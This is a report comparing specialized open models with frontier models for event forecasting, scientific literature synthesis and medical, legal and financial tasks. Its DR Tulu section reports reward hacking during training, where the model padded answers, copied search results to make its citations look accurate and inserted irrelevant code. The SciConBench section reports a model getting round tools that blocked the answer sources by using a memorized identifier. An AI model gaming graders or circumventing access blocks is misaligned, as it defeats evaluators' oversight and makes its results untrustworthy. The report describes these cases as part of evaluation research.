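| Market prices | 0.498 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.554 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.564 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.589 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.603 |
| GLM-5, open-weight, no forecasting training | 0.625 |
| GLM-4.5-Air after AlphaBet training | 0.626 |
| GLM-4.5-Air with an elaborate scaffold, no training | 0.671 |
| GLM-4.5-Air before training | 0.731 |
| Equal chances for every option | 0.771 |

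All five closed models in Forecast-Dojo beat all seven open-weight models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.650 without research tools, about as well as the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2 did with them (0.655).

AlphaBet's training brought GLM-4.5-Air level with GLM-5, a newer and larger model from the same developer that had no special training in forecasting. The training therefore improved the model by roughly as much as one generation of general progress. That is a large gain for a single project, but someone who had waited for GLM-5 would have got the same score. The same training could presumably improve GLM-5 too, though perhaps by less because GLM-5 starts from a higher level.

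The gap of 0.072 between the trained GLM-4.5-Air and GPT-5.6 Sol may come partly from combining two studies. Three other open-weight models appear in both, and each did better in Forecast-Dojo, by 0.014 to 0.065. The 95 per cent intervals in the AlphaBet experiment are also wide, running from 0.574 to 0.677 for the trained model and from 0.573 to 0.675 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Much of that width reflects how hard the events were, which affected both models, so the difference between them is more certain than the separate intervals suggest. Even so, the experiment cannot show that the two models' scores are within one or two hundredths of each other.

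A builder can get part of the improvement without training. BLF, a scaffold that makes the model keep an explicit record of its beliefs and update it as evidence comes in, improved GLM-4.5-Air's score from 0.731 to 0.671, more than half of the gain from AlphaBet. On the second test, FutureX, BLF achieved only about a quarter of the gain. Some kinds of training also work less well. When Ye and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate a larger model's research and forecasts, its score improved from 0.924 to 0.749, only slightly better than giving every option an equal chance.

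### Small models and scarce information

Some early wins by small models depended on the models being given little to read. In his Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) trained Qwen models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 512 busy Polymarket questions, each with a short news summary. After training, all three beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and size made no clear difference. When Levy supplied two longer summaries, the small models improved somewhat, but Claude improved significantly more. He concludes that the short summaries had limited every model by giving larger models too little information to benefit from their extra ability.

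In one example, a summary generated in October 2025 misrepresented what had happened to a ceasefire between Israel and Iran. The trained model's forecast, based on this summary, was 100 per cent, while the market price was close to zero. A reader who knew the subject or could search further might have noticed the mistake.

Levy scored the forecasts by how closely they agreed with market prices, so his result shows that a small model can learn to approximate those prices, but not whether it can predict events better. In October 2026 he added a note that eight of the 1,024 summaries contained the market price or a close figure. He calculated that this could account for at most 0.039 of the small model's lead of 0.2 to 0.3 over Claude, and Claude had read the same summaries.

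Mantic's model gained more from training when it was given more evidence, which is compatible with Levy's finding. Mantic compared a model with its own earlier version, while Levy compared small models with a much larger one. Richer evidence can make training more productive and still help the stronger model more. Mantic's model was also at least seventeen times the size of Levy's small models. For a ministry with a large archive and good search, Levy's finding is a reason not to choose the very smallest models.

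### What back-tests leave out

In a back-test, a model forecasts events that have already happened, without being shown the outcomes. Developers get results at once and can repeat the test on every new model. A live test uses events whose outcomes nobody knows yet, so it takes months, and a model released later cannot take the same test on equal terms.

Some designs try to make back-tests more realistic. FutureSim, which Goel and colleagues published in May 2026, replays the news in date order, so an agent has to revise its forecasts as events unfold. Ye and colleagues explain that agents in FutureSim also decide how to research, what to remember and when to move forward in time, while Forecast-Dojo takes every model through the same fixed dates. Both still use past events, but FutureSim is closer to a forecaster's work because its agents make these choices, and Forecast-Dojo's fixed dates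 make it easier to tell why one model did better than another.

Back-tests can favour specialized models in several ways. A fair test needs frontier models whose training data ends before the events begin, which rules out some of the newest ones. Training questions can overlap with the test period, as Mantic's did. The tools are also more limited than in real use. *Do Your Own Research* allowed three web searches per question, fewer than a company selling forecasts with Claude or GPT would normally allow. Its fine-tuned model had been trained under that limit on more than 2,000 questions, while the models it was compared with had not.

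Metaculus, which runs live forecasting contests, is openly doubtful about claims based on back-tests. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), its review of eleven of its own analyses, notes that most claims of bots matching the best humans relied on questions that had already resolved. By May 2026, nobody had reliably reproduced those results in large live tests. Live results have since come much closer to those claims, but mostly for systems that use frontier models.

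### Live tournaments

Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) combines a leaderboard of models given the same instructions, tournaments for outside developers' bots, and a comparison with professional forecasters. The Spring 2026 tournament had 173 bots and 297 scored questions. Each question stayed open for 90 minutes, and a team of ten professionals separately answered a third of them. Metaculus itself entered 65 bots with the same prompt but different models or search services. These bots typically searched the internet, made five forecasts and submitted a combined answer.

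*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) ranked these 65 bots against each other. The score compares the logarithm of each bot's probability with those of the others, and an average bot scores about zero. GPT-5.1 at high reasoning effort came first with 11.32 (95 per cent interval 7.18 to 15.45), and DeepSeek 3.2, the best open-weight model, came fifth with 7.22 (3.84 to 10.60). The intervals overlap considerably. A four-point difference means that GPT-5.1 typically gave about 4 per cent more probability to what happened, for example 52 per cent instead of 50. GPT-5.1 scored only 4.56 at ordinary effort, below DeepSeek, so how long a model reasoned seems to have mattered at least as much as whether its weights were public.

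DeepSeek 3.2 is a general model with no special forecasting training. Its result makes specialization look more promising than Forecast-Dojo does, because a builder who starts this close to the frontier needs less improvement to match it. But the single-prompt bots were well behind the tournament's leaders. The GPT-5.1 bot finished 18th overall, whereas a similar bot using o3 had come second a year earlier. Outside developers had by then built better scaffolds and adopted newer models.

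Most of those developers rent frontier models. Among the outside bot makers who answered Metaculus's survey, the top ten all used GPT-5.2 or later, and nine used GPT-5.4. Across all the answers, however, the link between model and score was weak. The correlation with performance was 0.20 for using any frontier model in the last step and 0.42 for using GPT-5.4, and neither was statistically significant after Wilson corrected for testing 33 features. The survey cannot show much about the value of frontier models because nearly every serious competitor uses one. *AI forecasting in 2026* found that the choice of model was the main difference between good and bad bots in the first four seasons, when that choice varied more. Metaculus's *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey* reports that by autumn 2025 scaffolds made a much larger difference "when everyone is using frontier models".

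The best bots have nearly caught up with the professionals. In the second quarter of 2025, the period of Mantic's test questions, a team of the ten best bots trailed the professional team by 20 points per question. In spring 2026 the gap was 1.25 points. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a latest gap of 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. At the Metaculus Cup, where bots compete directly with the site's human forecasters, bots held five of the top ten places in August 2026, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that enters such contests.

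ForecastBench, a live benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, supports the same conclusion. In July 2026 the institute announced that AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. By parity it meant that there was no statistically significant difference between them. *The copier line*, a critique of the benchmark, reports a p-value of 0.41 for the test of whether the leading system, Cassi, was more accurate than the superforecasters. If they were equally good, a lead as large as Cassi's would arise by chance about 41 per cent of the time. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values of 0.14 to 0.16.

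The critique also compares the forecasters with the market prices that the benchmark shows them. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did worse than they would have by copying the price, and none demonstrably beat it. As in *Do Your Own Research*, scores are a weaker measure of skill at independent research once everyone can see the price. This matters for the health ministry, whose question about a particular strain of bird flu may have no active market.

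These live results mainly concern frontier models with good scaffolds. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes an AI superforecaster as "usually a frontier model like ChatGPT or Claude", modified to forecast well. Mantic reports that its tournament successes up to autumn 2025 came without fine-tuning. The live contests therefore show that the standard a specialized model must meet has risen quickly, but they provide much less evidence about whether one could meet it, because few developers seem to have entered a specialized model.

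### Fine-tuned models in live contests

One developer entered a fine-tuned model in a small Metaculus tournament in autumn 2025 and described the result in the LessWrong post *Scaffolding vs reinforcement finetuning for AI forecasting*. The developer fine-tuned o4-mini, a closed model, through OpenAI's own service, so the experiment tested specialization but not independence from frontier companies. On 35 questions, the fine-tuned bot averaged 3.23 points, compared with 4.16 for Metaculus's simple bot using ordinary o4-mini and 1.82 for the same bot with more reasoning.

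The fine-tuned bot did better than the ordinary bot on the 9 numerical questions, scoring 14.59 points against 9.25, but worse on the 26 yes-or-no questions, scoring −0.70 against 2.40. Random guessing scores zero. In its largest mistakes, the fine-tuned bot tended to trust authoritative sources too much. One question was whether the Metaculus community would raise its probability that certain American tax credits would start to require domestic materials. The fine-tuned bot found several law firms that agreed a new law contained this requirement, and answered 74 per cent. The ordinary bot correctly doubted that the community would move within two weeks, and answered 15 per cent. However, the fine-tuned bot also had a more complicated scaffold, and 35 questions are very few, so the training may not have caused the worse results.

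A fine-tuned open-weight model has also competed live. *We should be scaling RL on forecasting* describes a version of DeepSeek V3.1 trained to forecast using search, financial data and other tools restricted to past information. Its author recounts an Oxford thesis that closely matches Levy's, so the two sources are probably not independent. The trained model clearly beat much larger closed models in a back-test on 100 questions from the Spring 2026 tournament. In March 2026, the author entered one version in Metaculus's live competitions, where it won a few hundred dollars.

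This result is encouraging because it shows that a skill learned on replayed information carried over to real forecasting. The live tools worked better than the restricted ones used in training. But the winnings don't measure the system against any frontier model, and the author acknowledges that it could not yet beat the best AI forecasters, which seem to rely on heavy research scaffolds and combine several models. Metaculus already enters dozens of models with the same prompt. If it added a fine-tuned open-weight model and the same model before fine-tuning, a few seasons would show how much of the back-tested gain carries over to live questions and how far the fine-tuned model still trails the newest frontier model.

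## Literature synthesis with open models and with frontier assistants

The ministry's analyst needs a summary of vaccine trials, and no later event will show whether that summary was good. Anyone who trains or tests a model for literature synthesis therefore has to decide first what counts as a good answer. Specialized models look much better under some definitions than under others.

The best-documented open models for literature synthesis come from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, and the University of Washington. Asai, He and colleagues (2024) introduced the OpenScholar system, and *Nature* published the study in February 2026.

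### How OpenScholar builds an answer

OpenScholar draws on 45 million open-access papers. Its developers split these into about 235 million passages of 250 words and attached the paper's title to each passage. The system answers a question in five steps.

1. A small model called a retriever converts the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the 100 passages with the most similar lists. OpenScholar adds papers from Semantic Scholar, Ai2's academic search engine, and from a web search restricted to academic sites.
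2. Another small model, the reranker, reads the question together with each passage and scores how relevant the passage is. This is slower than comparing lists of numbers, but it weeds out passages that resemble the question without helping to answer it. At most three passages per paper go through, frequently cited papers get extra credit, and the best ten passages go to a language model.
3. The language model drafts an answer, with markers that link statements to passages.
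4. It then writes up to three comments on its own draft. If a comment points out that something is missing, the model can also write a new search query and get more passages. It revises the draft comment by comment.
5. It looks for claims that need a source and lack one, and inserts citations.

The last step finds a source for a claim the model has already written. It does not show that the rest of the literature supports the claim, so the analyst would still have to check whether the tool cited one favourable trial and missed several others.

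Any capable language model can carry out the last three steps. Asai and colleagues tried them with GPT-4o, with the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1, and with OpenScholar-8B. They made OpenScholar-8B by fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on about 130,000 examples. The larger Llama had generated many of those examples by going through the same steps, so the smaller model was trained to comment and revise as well as to write finished answers.

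### Sixteen scientists and an old rival

To test the system, the team built ScholarQABench, which has 2,967 expert-written questions in computer science, physics, neuroscience and biomedicine. Scientists wrote answers to 108 of them, spending an average of 56 minutes on each. Sixteen scientists then compared these answers with the models' answers. They preferred OpenScholar-8B's answer to the expert's 51 per cent of the time. They preferred GPT-4o's answer 70 per cent of the time when it used the same pipeline, and about 31 per cent of the time when it worked without retrieval.

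OpenScholar's answers were also longer than the experts'. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* gives average lengths of 1,447 and 706 words for the two versions of OpenScholar, against 424 for the experts, and quotes the study's explanation that OpenScholar won mainly on breadth and depth. That is an advantage for a reader who wants coverage. But an expert with a second hour could also have written more, and a ministry would normally compare the tool with a review that took weeks.

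According to Nature Asia's *Computer science* (2026), the journal's press release, OpenScholar-8B scored 6.1 points higher than GPT-4o on the automatic measure of correctness and 5.5 points higher than PaperQA2, a literature tool that ran on GPT-4o. GPT-4o also invented 78 to 90 per cent of its citations, but it had to recall references from memory, which is not a sensible way to use a frontier model for literature synthesis now.

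Turner (2026), in *OpenScholar Synthesizes Scientific Literature and Reduces Hallucitations*, calls GPT-4o "a deprecated model that no one uses anymore". In his experience, the best models of spring 2026 invented far fewer references. He listed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and commercial research assistants among the systems that nobody had tested against OpenScholar. The expert comparison is therefore good evidence that a small open model with a library can satisfy scientists, but it provides very little evidence about how such a model compares with the systems the ministry could pay to use today.

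### Retrieval gains and model gains

Readers can use the preprint's results to separate the library's benefit from the model's. The table shows correctness scores out of 100 on the benchmark's 100 computer-science questions.

| Language model | Alone | With retrieved passages | In the full pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.9 | 46.7 | 51.1, after fine-tuning |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.9 | 48.5 | 52.5 |
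| GPT-4o | 45.0 | 52.4 | 57.7 |

Retrieved passages raised GPT-4o's score by 7.4 points, and the rest of the pipeline added another 5.3, without any change to its weights. The small fine-tuned model outscored GPT-4o only when GPT-4o had no retrieved passages. With the same passages but no other part of the pipeline, GPT-4o scored slightly higher than the fine-tuned model did with the full pipeline. When both used the full pipeline, GPT-4o led by 6.6 points.

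It is harder to tell how much the fine-tuning contributed. Moving from plain retrieval to the full pipeline raised the small Llama's score by 4.4 points and the large Llama's by 4.0, although only the small one was also fine-tuned. Citation quality rose by 21.8 and 21.4 points, respectively. Fine-tuning may still have been necessary, because an 8B model without it might write comments on its drafts that are too poor to improve the revisions. The main results do not include the full pipeline with an 8B model that was not fine-tuned.

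OpenScholar-8B cited sources better than GPT-4o in the same pipeline, scoring 47.9 against 39.5 on a measure that combines citation precision and recall. Precision is the share of citations that support their statements, and recall is the share of statements needing a source that have a valid one. But the large Llama model scored 45.9 without fine-tuning, so the gap may be due more to GPT-4o's weakness at citing than to specialization.

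The retriever and the reranker, with only 110 million and 340 million parameters, are among the most useful specialized models here. Asai and colleagues trained both on scientific text and released them, so a builder who prefers a frontier API can use them too.

### Training a model to do its own research

In OpenScholar, ordinary code fixes the order of the steps. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a model to decide what to search for, which pages to open and when to start writing. DR Tulu-8B is an agent in that sense, although it produces a report for a person to read. It can search the web, open a page, or search the text of open-access papers. It attaches each citation to a short supporting passage instead of a whole web page.

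Training began with imitation. The model, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen, learned from about 16,000 example research sessions, written by GPT-5, which showed it how to plan, search and cite. Then came reinforcement learning on about 9,000 questions with a variant of GRPO, the method that the forecasting teams used. With no outcome to supply a score, Shao and colleagues gave each question its own rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and had another language model mark the answer against it:

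S = Σ wₖJₖ ÷ Σ⁺ wₖ

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and Jₖ is the judge's mark of 0, 0.5 or 1 for how far the answer meets it. The sum on the right (Σ⁺) includes only the positive weights. Faults have negative weights, so an answer that meets every positive criterion and has no faults scores 1. If the rubric for the vaccine summary gives 2 points for naming the trials in humans, 1 for stating how certain the evidence is, and −1 for padding, then an answer that names the trials, is vague about certainty and contains padding scores (2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 − 1 × 1) ÷ 3 = 0.5.

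Good criteria are hard to write in advance. When a language model wrote them from memory, only 22 per cent named something specific that the answer should contain, such as a particular finding. The share rose to 56 per cent when the model searched the web first. Even specific criteria cannot cover every way the model in training might earn points without doing the work.

The rubrics therefore change during training. At each step the model answers a question several times, and a second model reads the answers, the searches behind them and the current rubric. The second model then adds criteria that reward useful discoveries and others that penalize tricks. These tricks include copying search results word for word, which makes the citations look accurate, and padding the answer with irrelevant statements that have sources. In a trial on a single request for a survey article, the model began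 to put Python code in its answers, and new criteria against irrelevant code made this less common.

The algorithm then discards any added criterion on which all the answers got the same mark, and keeps a limited number of those on which the marks differed most. GRPO subtracts the group's average, so a criterion that every answer meets has no effect on what the model learns. The criteria from the initial web search, which cover the basic requirements, remain throughout.

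### A near tie, and where it comes from

Shao and colleagues compared DR Tulu with open and closed research assistants on four benchmarks.

| System | ScholarQA-CS2 (computer science) | HealthBench (medical questions) | ResearchQA (scientific literature) | DeepResearchBench (general topics) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with the same search tools | 57.2 | 5.9 | 46.3 | 18.2 | 31.9 |
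| The same model after imitation | 72.3 | 38.1 | 68.5 | 39.0 | about 54 |
| DR Tulu-8B, after both stages | 86.8 | 50.2 | 74.3 | 43.4 | 63.7 |
| A fixed pipeline from Ai2 with Claude Sonnet | 87.7 | 32.0 | 75.0 | 36.1 | 57.7 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 79.6 | 53.8 | 79.2 | 46.9 | 64.9 |

Training doubled the small model's average, and imitation accounts for about two thirds of the gain. OpenScholar's results suggested that improvement comes mainly from the library and the pipeline, but here the library was the same before and after training. The difference is that this model runs its own searches, which a small model needs training to do, whereas a fixed pipeline makes most of the decisions for it. The untrained Qwen averaged 36.5 when it was given retrieved passages and 31.9 when it had to use the search tools itself.

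DR Tulu averaged 1.2 points below OpenAI Deep Research across four benchmarks. It led only on ScholarQA-CS2 and trailed by 3.5 to 4.9 points on the other three. Without ScholarQA-CS2, DR Tulu would average 56.0 and OpenAI Deep Research 60.0. Another closed system had the highest average in the comparison, 65.8.

ScholarQA-CS2 awards half its marks for citations. The table below breaks its score down.

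| | DR Tulu-8B | OpenAI Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the expected points | 89.6 | 91.5 |
| Relevance of the answer | 95.4 | 95.6 |
| Citation precision | 88.6 | 77.4 |
| Citation recall | 73.7 | 43.1 |

(OpenAI's four figures average 76.9, not the reported 79.6. If the lower number is right, OpenAI's overall lead shrinks to about half a point.)

The two systems covered the subject about equally well, and DR Tulu's advantage is entirely in its citations. The analyst might care about citations more than anything else in the table, because if fewer than half of the claims that need a source have a valid one, she has to check the rest herself. But the advantage may come partly from format. Closed assistants usually cite a whole web page, while DR Tulu cites the passage, which is easier for both her and a grader to check. The benchmark also comes from Ai2, which helped build DR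 Tulu. According to Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026), the benchmark grew out of the computer-science part of ScholarQABench.

Language models did nearly all the grading, both in training and on the benchmarks. A model trained for 1,900 steps against one automatic grader may have learned what such graders reward. Changing the rubric catches some tricks, but only those the model writing the rubric can detect. Shao and colleagues counter that the training questions were often quite different from those in the benchmarks.

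Rubrics can also reward an answer for looking good. In the original ScholarQABench, 40 per cent of the correctness score in computer science depended on general qualities such as length, expertise, citations and excerpts, and 60 per cent on points that experts had listed. When two experts wrote separate rubrics for the same ten questions, the resulting scores correlated at 0.79. The correlation fell to 0.60 without the general part, so the experts agreed less about the substance than the combined score suggests.

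Finally, OpenAI's results on HealthBench and ResearchQA come from samples of 100 questions, because running the system on all of them would have cost too much. If scores on individual questions have a standard deviation of 25 points (an illustrative value), the margin of error on such a sample is about ±5 points, which is larger than OpenAI's lead on either benchmark. The comparison shows that an 8B model came close to a leading 2025 assistant on these tests, but it doesn't establish which was better.

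### Equal access to papers

One assistant can beat another simply because it searches a better collection. Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this advantage in *AstaBench*, a suite of 11 benchmarks that includes ScholarQA-CS2. The suite provides standard tools for searching the scientific literature and hides papers published after a cut-off date. The team tested 57 agents, though the commercial products still used their own search.

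Ai2's Asta Scholar QA and two commercial tools, Elicit and SciSpace Deep Review, did best on ScholarQA-CS2, scoring about 85 per cent or more. Their lead again came from their citation scores. A simple general agent, which only alternates between reasoning and calling tools, was not far behind the other commercial products. Replacing o3 with the newer GPT-5 raised that agent's score by 13.4 points, while most of Ai2's specialized agents did worse with GPT-5. Bragg and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have tuned GPT-5 for this simple way of working, and that workflows built for one application may become less useful if this continues.

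This weakens the lesson from OpenScholar in one respect. GPT-4o gained a great deal from a purpose-built pipeline in 2024, but later frontier models do more of the pipeline's work unaided. Spending months on a scaffold therefore carries the same risk of obsolescence as fine-tuning a model.

Across all 11 benchmarks, the best agent with an open-weight model scored 11.1 per cent, and the best agent with closed models scored 53.0 per cent. These totals are a poor guide to the ministry's choice because six of the benchmarks test coding, data analysis or whole research projects, and because the open-weight agent used Llama 4 Scout, a general model not trained for literature synthesis.

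### A test against Cochrane reviews

The closest test to the ministry's task comes from outside Ai2. For *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) built SciConBench from Cochrane's systematic reviews of medical evidence, which inform clinical practice and health policy. Each of its 9,214 questions states a review's objective, and the review's published conclusion serves as the answer. The main comparison used 268 reviews published after the tested models' training data ended.

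A language model breaks the assistant's conclusion and the reviewers' conclusion into single facts. Precision is then

(share of the assistant's facts that the review supports) × (1 − share that it contradicts)

Recall is the share of the reviewers' facts that the assistant's answer covers. F1 combines precision and recall, and is low if either is low. Suppose the ministry's tool gives ten facts about a vaccine, of which the review supports five and contradicts one. Its precision is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If it also covers four of the reviewers' ten facts, its recall is 0.40 and its F1 is about 0.42.

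Because the answers are online, Jung and colleagues ran each assistant twice, once with ordinary web access and once with tools that block Cochrane's reviews and anything published after them. The blocking needed repairs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, once bypassed it by using a memorized identifier to request a review from another database.

| System | F1 with ordinary web access | F1 with the answers blocked |
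|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3-deep-research | 0.508 | 0.337 |
| OpenAI's o4-mini-deep-research | 0.427 | 0.315 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.213 | 0.194 |
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.175 | 0.145 |

DR Tulu came last under both conditions. With the answers blocked, its F1 was less than half that of o3-deep-research, and the 0.192 gap is about five times the smallest difference the sample could reliably detect. GPT-5.1 scored 0.332 without searching, nearly twice DR Tulu's score when it could search the open web. These results are hard to reconcile with the near tie on Shao and colleagues' benchmarks.

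Some of the discrepancy may come from the format. Jung and colleagues asked for a single paragraph, while Shao and colleagues had trained DR Tulu mostly to write longer reports, and the forecasting experiments showed that a small model's skill can transfer poorly to a new format. But how the answers were graded probably matters more. A report can attach an accurate citation to every sentence and still reach the wrong overall verdict, for example by treating a small positive trial as settling the question. Comparing the verdict with the Cochrane reviewers' conclusion would reveal this mistake, but measuring citation precision would not.

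The grading is again automatic, but Jung and colleagues checked it against doctors. On precision, the automatic judge agreed with an individual doctor 69.5 per cent of the time, and the two doctors agreed with each other 69.1 per cent of the time. On recall, the figures were 85.4 and 83.2 per cent. The judge receives only a review's abstract and plain-language summary, since the full text may be behind a paywall, so it can mark a correct detail from the body of the review as unsupported. That would lower every system's precision, but it does not explain why DR Tulu also had the lowest recall. With the answers blocked, its conclusions covered about a sixth of the reviewers' facts.

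None of the systems was reliable enough to use without checking its conclusions. Between 45 and 84 per cent of the conclusions, depending on the system and the conditions, contained at least one claim that contradicted the review. Typical mistakes were reversing the effect of a treatment and overstating the quality of the evidence.

Search also helped less than OpenScholar's results would suggest. Jung and colleagues also ran three general models without tools. Compared with those runs, searching with the answers blocked lowered GPT-5.1's F1 from 0.332 to 0.300 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.239 to 0.194, and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's only from 0.291 to 0.297. The team read 20 research logs closely and found retrieval errors in six and synthesis failures in 18, such as presenting very uncertain evidence as firm or inventing the size of an effect. Retrieval still gives the analyst references she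 can check, which F1 does not measure, but finding the right papers is now a smaller problem than drawing the right conclusion from them.

### Open models in late 2026

Jung and colleagues have since added newer models. With ordinary web access, two general open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 0.469 and 0.445, better than every system in the table except o3-deep-research. On this evidence, a ministry that has to keep its files on its own servers would do better with a large general open-weight model than with a small one trained for literature synthesis. The same pattern appeared in forecasting, where GLM-5 matched a specially trained version of its smaller predecessor.

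However, these two scores come from runs in which the models could find the Cochrane reviews. Blocking the answers reduced the gains from search for the newer open-weight models too. With the answers blocked, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411, well above o3-deep-research's 0.337, and no model exceeded 0.49 on precision, recall or F1. Princeton University's *SciConBench*, a live dashboard, now tests the latest model from each of seven leading laboratories every month on newly published reviews.

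Ai2 has released two more specialized models. AstaBrief-8B, from October 2026, only does the writing. It takes a question and a set of retrieved excerpts and produces a report with citations. According to the model's accompanying page, *AstaBrief-8B*, Ai2 trained it on pairs of reports on real users' questions. Two language models picked the better report in each pair, and Ai2 kept only the pairs on which they agreed. Training then made the model more likely to write like the preferred report. The judges' choices matched human preferences 95 per cent of the time, but people can prefer a report that reads well to one that is right, and few readers check a report's conclusion against a full systematic review.

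In *Open-sourcing AstaBrief, the fast report-generation model in Asta*, Wiggers (2026) rightly says that scientists need models that preserve what the evidence supports instead of "quietly broadening a study's conclusions". This is one of the failures that Jung and colleagues found in frontier assistants, so an 8B model that had learned to avoid it would have an advantage over the larger models. Running AstaBrief on the Cochrane questions, with the same excerpts for every model, would show whether it avoids this failure.

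The other release, Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* (1 December 2026), presents an even smaller model, a research agent with 4 billion parameters that learned to search entirely in simulated environments. The Cochrane questions would be a good test for it too, given how its predecessor did.

### Papers that the tools miss

OpenScholar's library contains only open-access papers. When its web search finds a paper behind a paywall, it gets only the abstract. In their comparison with PaperQA2, Asai and colleagues also could not give that tool the licensed papers it can read, and they acknowledge that this may have hurt its performance. For the vaccine summary, an abstract often gives a trial's main result but leaves out the side effects or the number of people who dropped out.

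Literature assistants can also miss open-access papers. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) examined reports from Asta, the Ai2 research assistant whose report function was developed from OpenScholar. The reports typically cited 20 to 40 references in about 2,400 words, and asking the same question at two different times produced substantially different references. Some references had inaccurate details, and a large share came from a few journals. Part of the cause is Semantic Scholar's database, which has gaps in coverage and favours recent, highly cited papers whose titles match the query.

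OpenScholar's reranker also scores papers higher when they have more citations, which puts a new bird flu vaccine trial at a disadvantage because few papers have had time to cite it. Changing the base model would not help, since the ranking happens before the language model receives the papers. The ministry could improve its results more by asking the question several times, pooling the references, and adding the full text of papers it already has a licence for.

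## How long specialized models keep their lead in medicine, law and finance

In forecasting and literature synthesis, newer general models caught up with smaller specialized models. There is a longer record of such comparisons in medicine, law and finance, where companies already sell specialized products to doctors, lawyers and traders.

### Size, openness and specialization

Comparisons in these fields tend to mix up three gaps.

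- The size gap lies between a small model and a large one. A small model costs less to run and fits on a modest computer.
- The openness gap lies between models whose weights anyone can download and models that only their developers can run.
- The specialization gap lies between a model with extra training for one field and a model without it.

MedGemma, a family of medical models that Google lets anyone download, differs from GPT-5 in all three ways. If MedGemma loses to GPT-5, the medical training may still have helped, but too little to make up for the difference in size. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that, apart from MedGemma-27B, which often came second, the medical models did no better than several general ones. The paper cautions that this doesn't show medical fine-tuning is useless, because the models also differed in age, scale of training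 and overall ability. The cleanest way to isolate the effect of specialized training is to test the same base model before and after it.

Headlines also make the gaps harder to interpret. Dennstädt's article in *Medicine* has a headline about "specialized small language models", but the study it covers compared two finished clinical products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with general models and did not test the effect of size.

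### BloombergGPT

In March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg described a 50-billion-parameter model that it had trained from scratch on financial and general text. *BloombergGPT* (2023) compares it with three general models of the time: GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters), OPT (66 billion) and BLOOM (176 billion). Bloomberg's researchers could not run GPT-3, so they quoted its published scores where these existed.

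BloombergGPT scored highest on most of the financial tests. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) reports that it was far ahead on sentiment analysis, judging whether a text is good or bad news for a company. BLOOM was slightly better at picking out names in text, with 64.8 points to BloombergGPT's 62.6. When the models also had to work out which company a name referred to, BloombergGPT led with 64.8, followed by OPT with 58.8.

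BloombergGPT's lead was short. By May, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023) was examining whether general models could do the same kind of work, and such models soon equalled or passed BloombergGPT on many finance tasks. GPT-4, which came out the same month as BloombergGPT, took an estimated 120 times as much computation to train. The research group Epoch AI puts GPT-4's training at 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. BloombergGPT's took about 1.7 × 10²³, by the usual estimate of six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text.

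The episode shows that a large enough size gap can outweigh specialization. It shows little about how much financial training helps at equal size, where BloombergGPT had done well. *Evaluation and Benchmarking Suite for Financial Large Language Models and Agents* (2026) overstates the case for specialization when it says that BloombergGPT proved domain-specific models more effective for financial tasks, since stronger general models soon overtook the rivals it beat. According to the same paper, two of the five public financial tests and five of Bloomberg's twelve internal ones covered sentiment analysis. The other seven internal tests were about names. None of the twelve required a forecast or a recommendation, so a ministry can learn little about advice from either the early wins or the later defeats.

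### Two studies of OpenEvidence

OpenEvidence answers doctors' questions from the medical literature. In June 2026, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, published a comparison of OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The general models scored higher in all three parts. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Gemini got 97.4 per cent on licensing exam questions, compared with 89.6 for OpenEvidence and 88.4 for UpToDate. On HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations, GPT scored 88.0, OpenEvidence 62.6 and UpToDate 61.3.

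In *Generalist Versus Specialist*, Spichak (2026) describes the dispute that followed. Peer reviewers had already objected that general models may have learned the public test answers in training, so Oermann's team added 100 questions based on doctors' real queries. Three doctors from a panel of 12 rated each answer without knowing which system had written it. OpenEvidence still called for a retraction, alleging an undisclosed conflict of interest and flawed methods, but Oermann stood by the study.

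A second study, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), reached the opposite result. It used 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence during one week in June 2026. For each question, a doctor from the matching specialty saw two answers, without the names of the systems that wrote them, and chose the better one or called it a tie. 149 doctors made 1,156 comparisons. The table shows each system's win rate minus its loss rate, in percentage points, when the doctors saw the text without citations.

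| System | Accuracy | Clinical usefulness |
|---|---|---|
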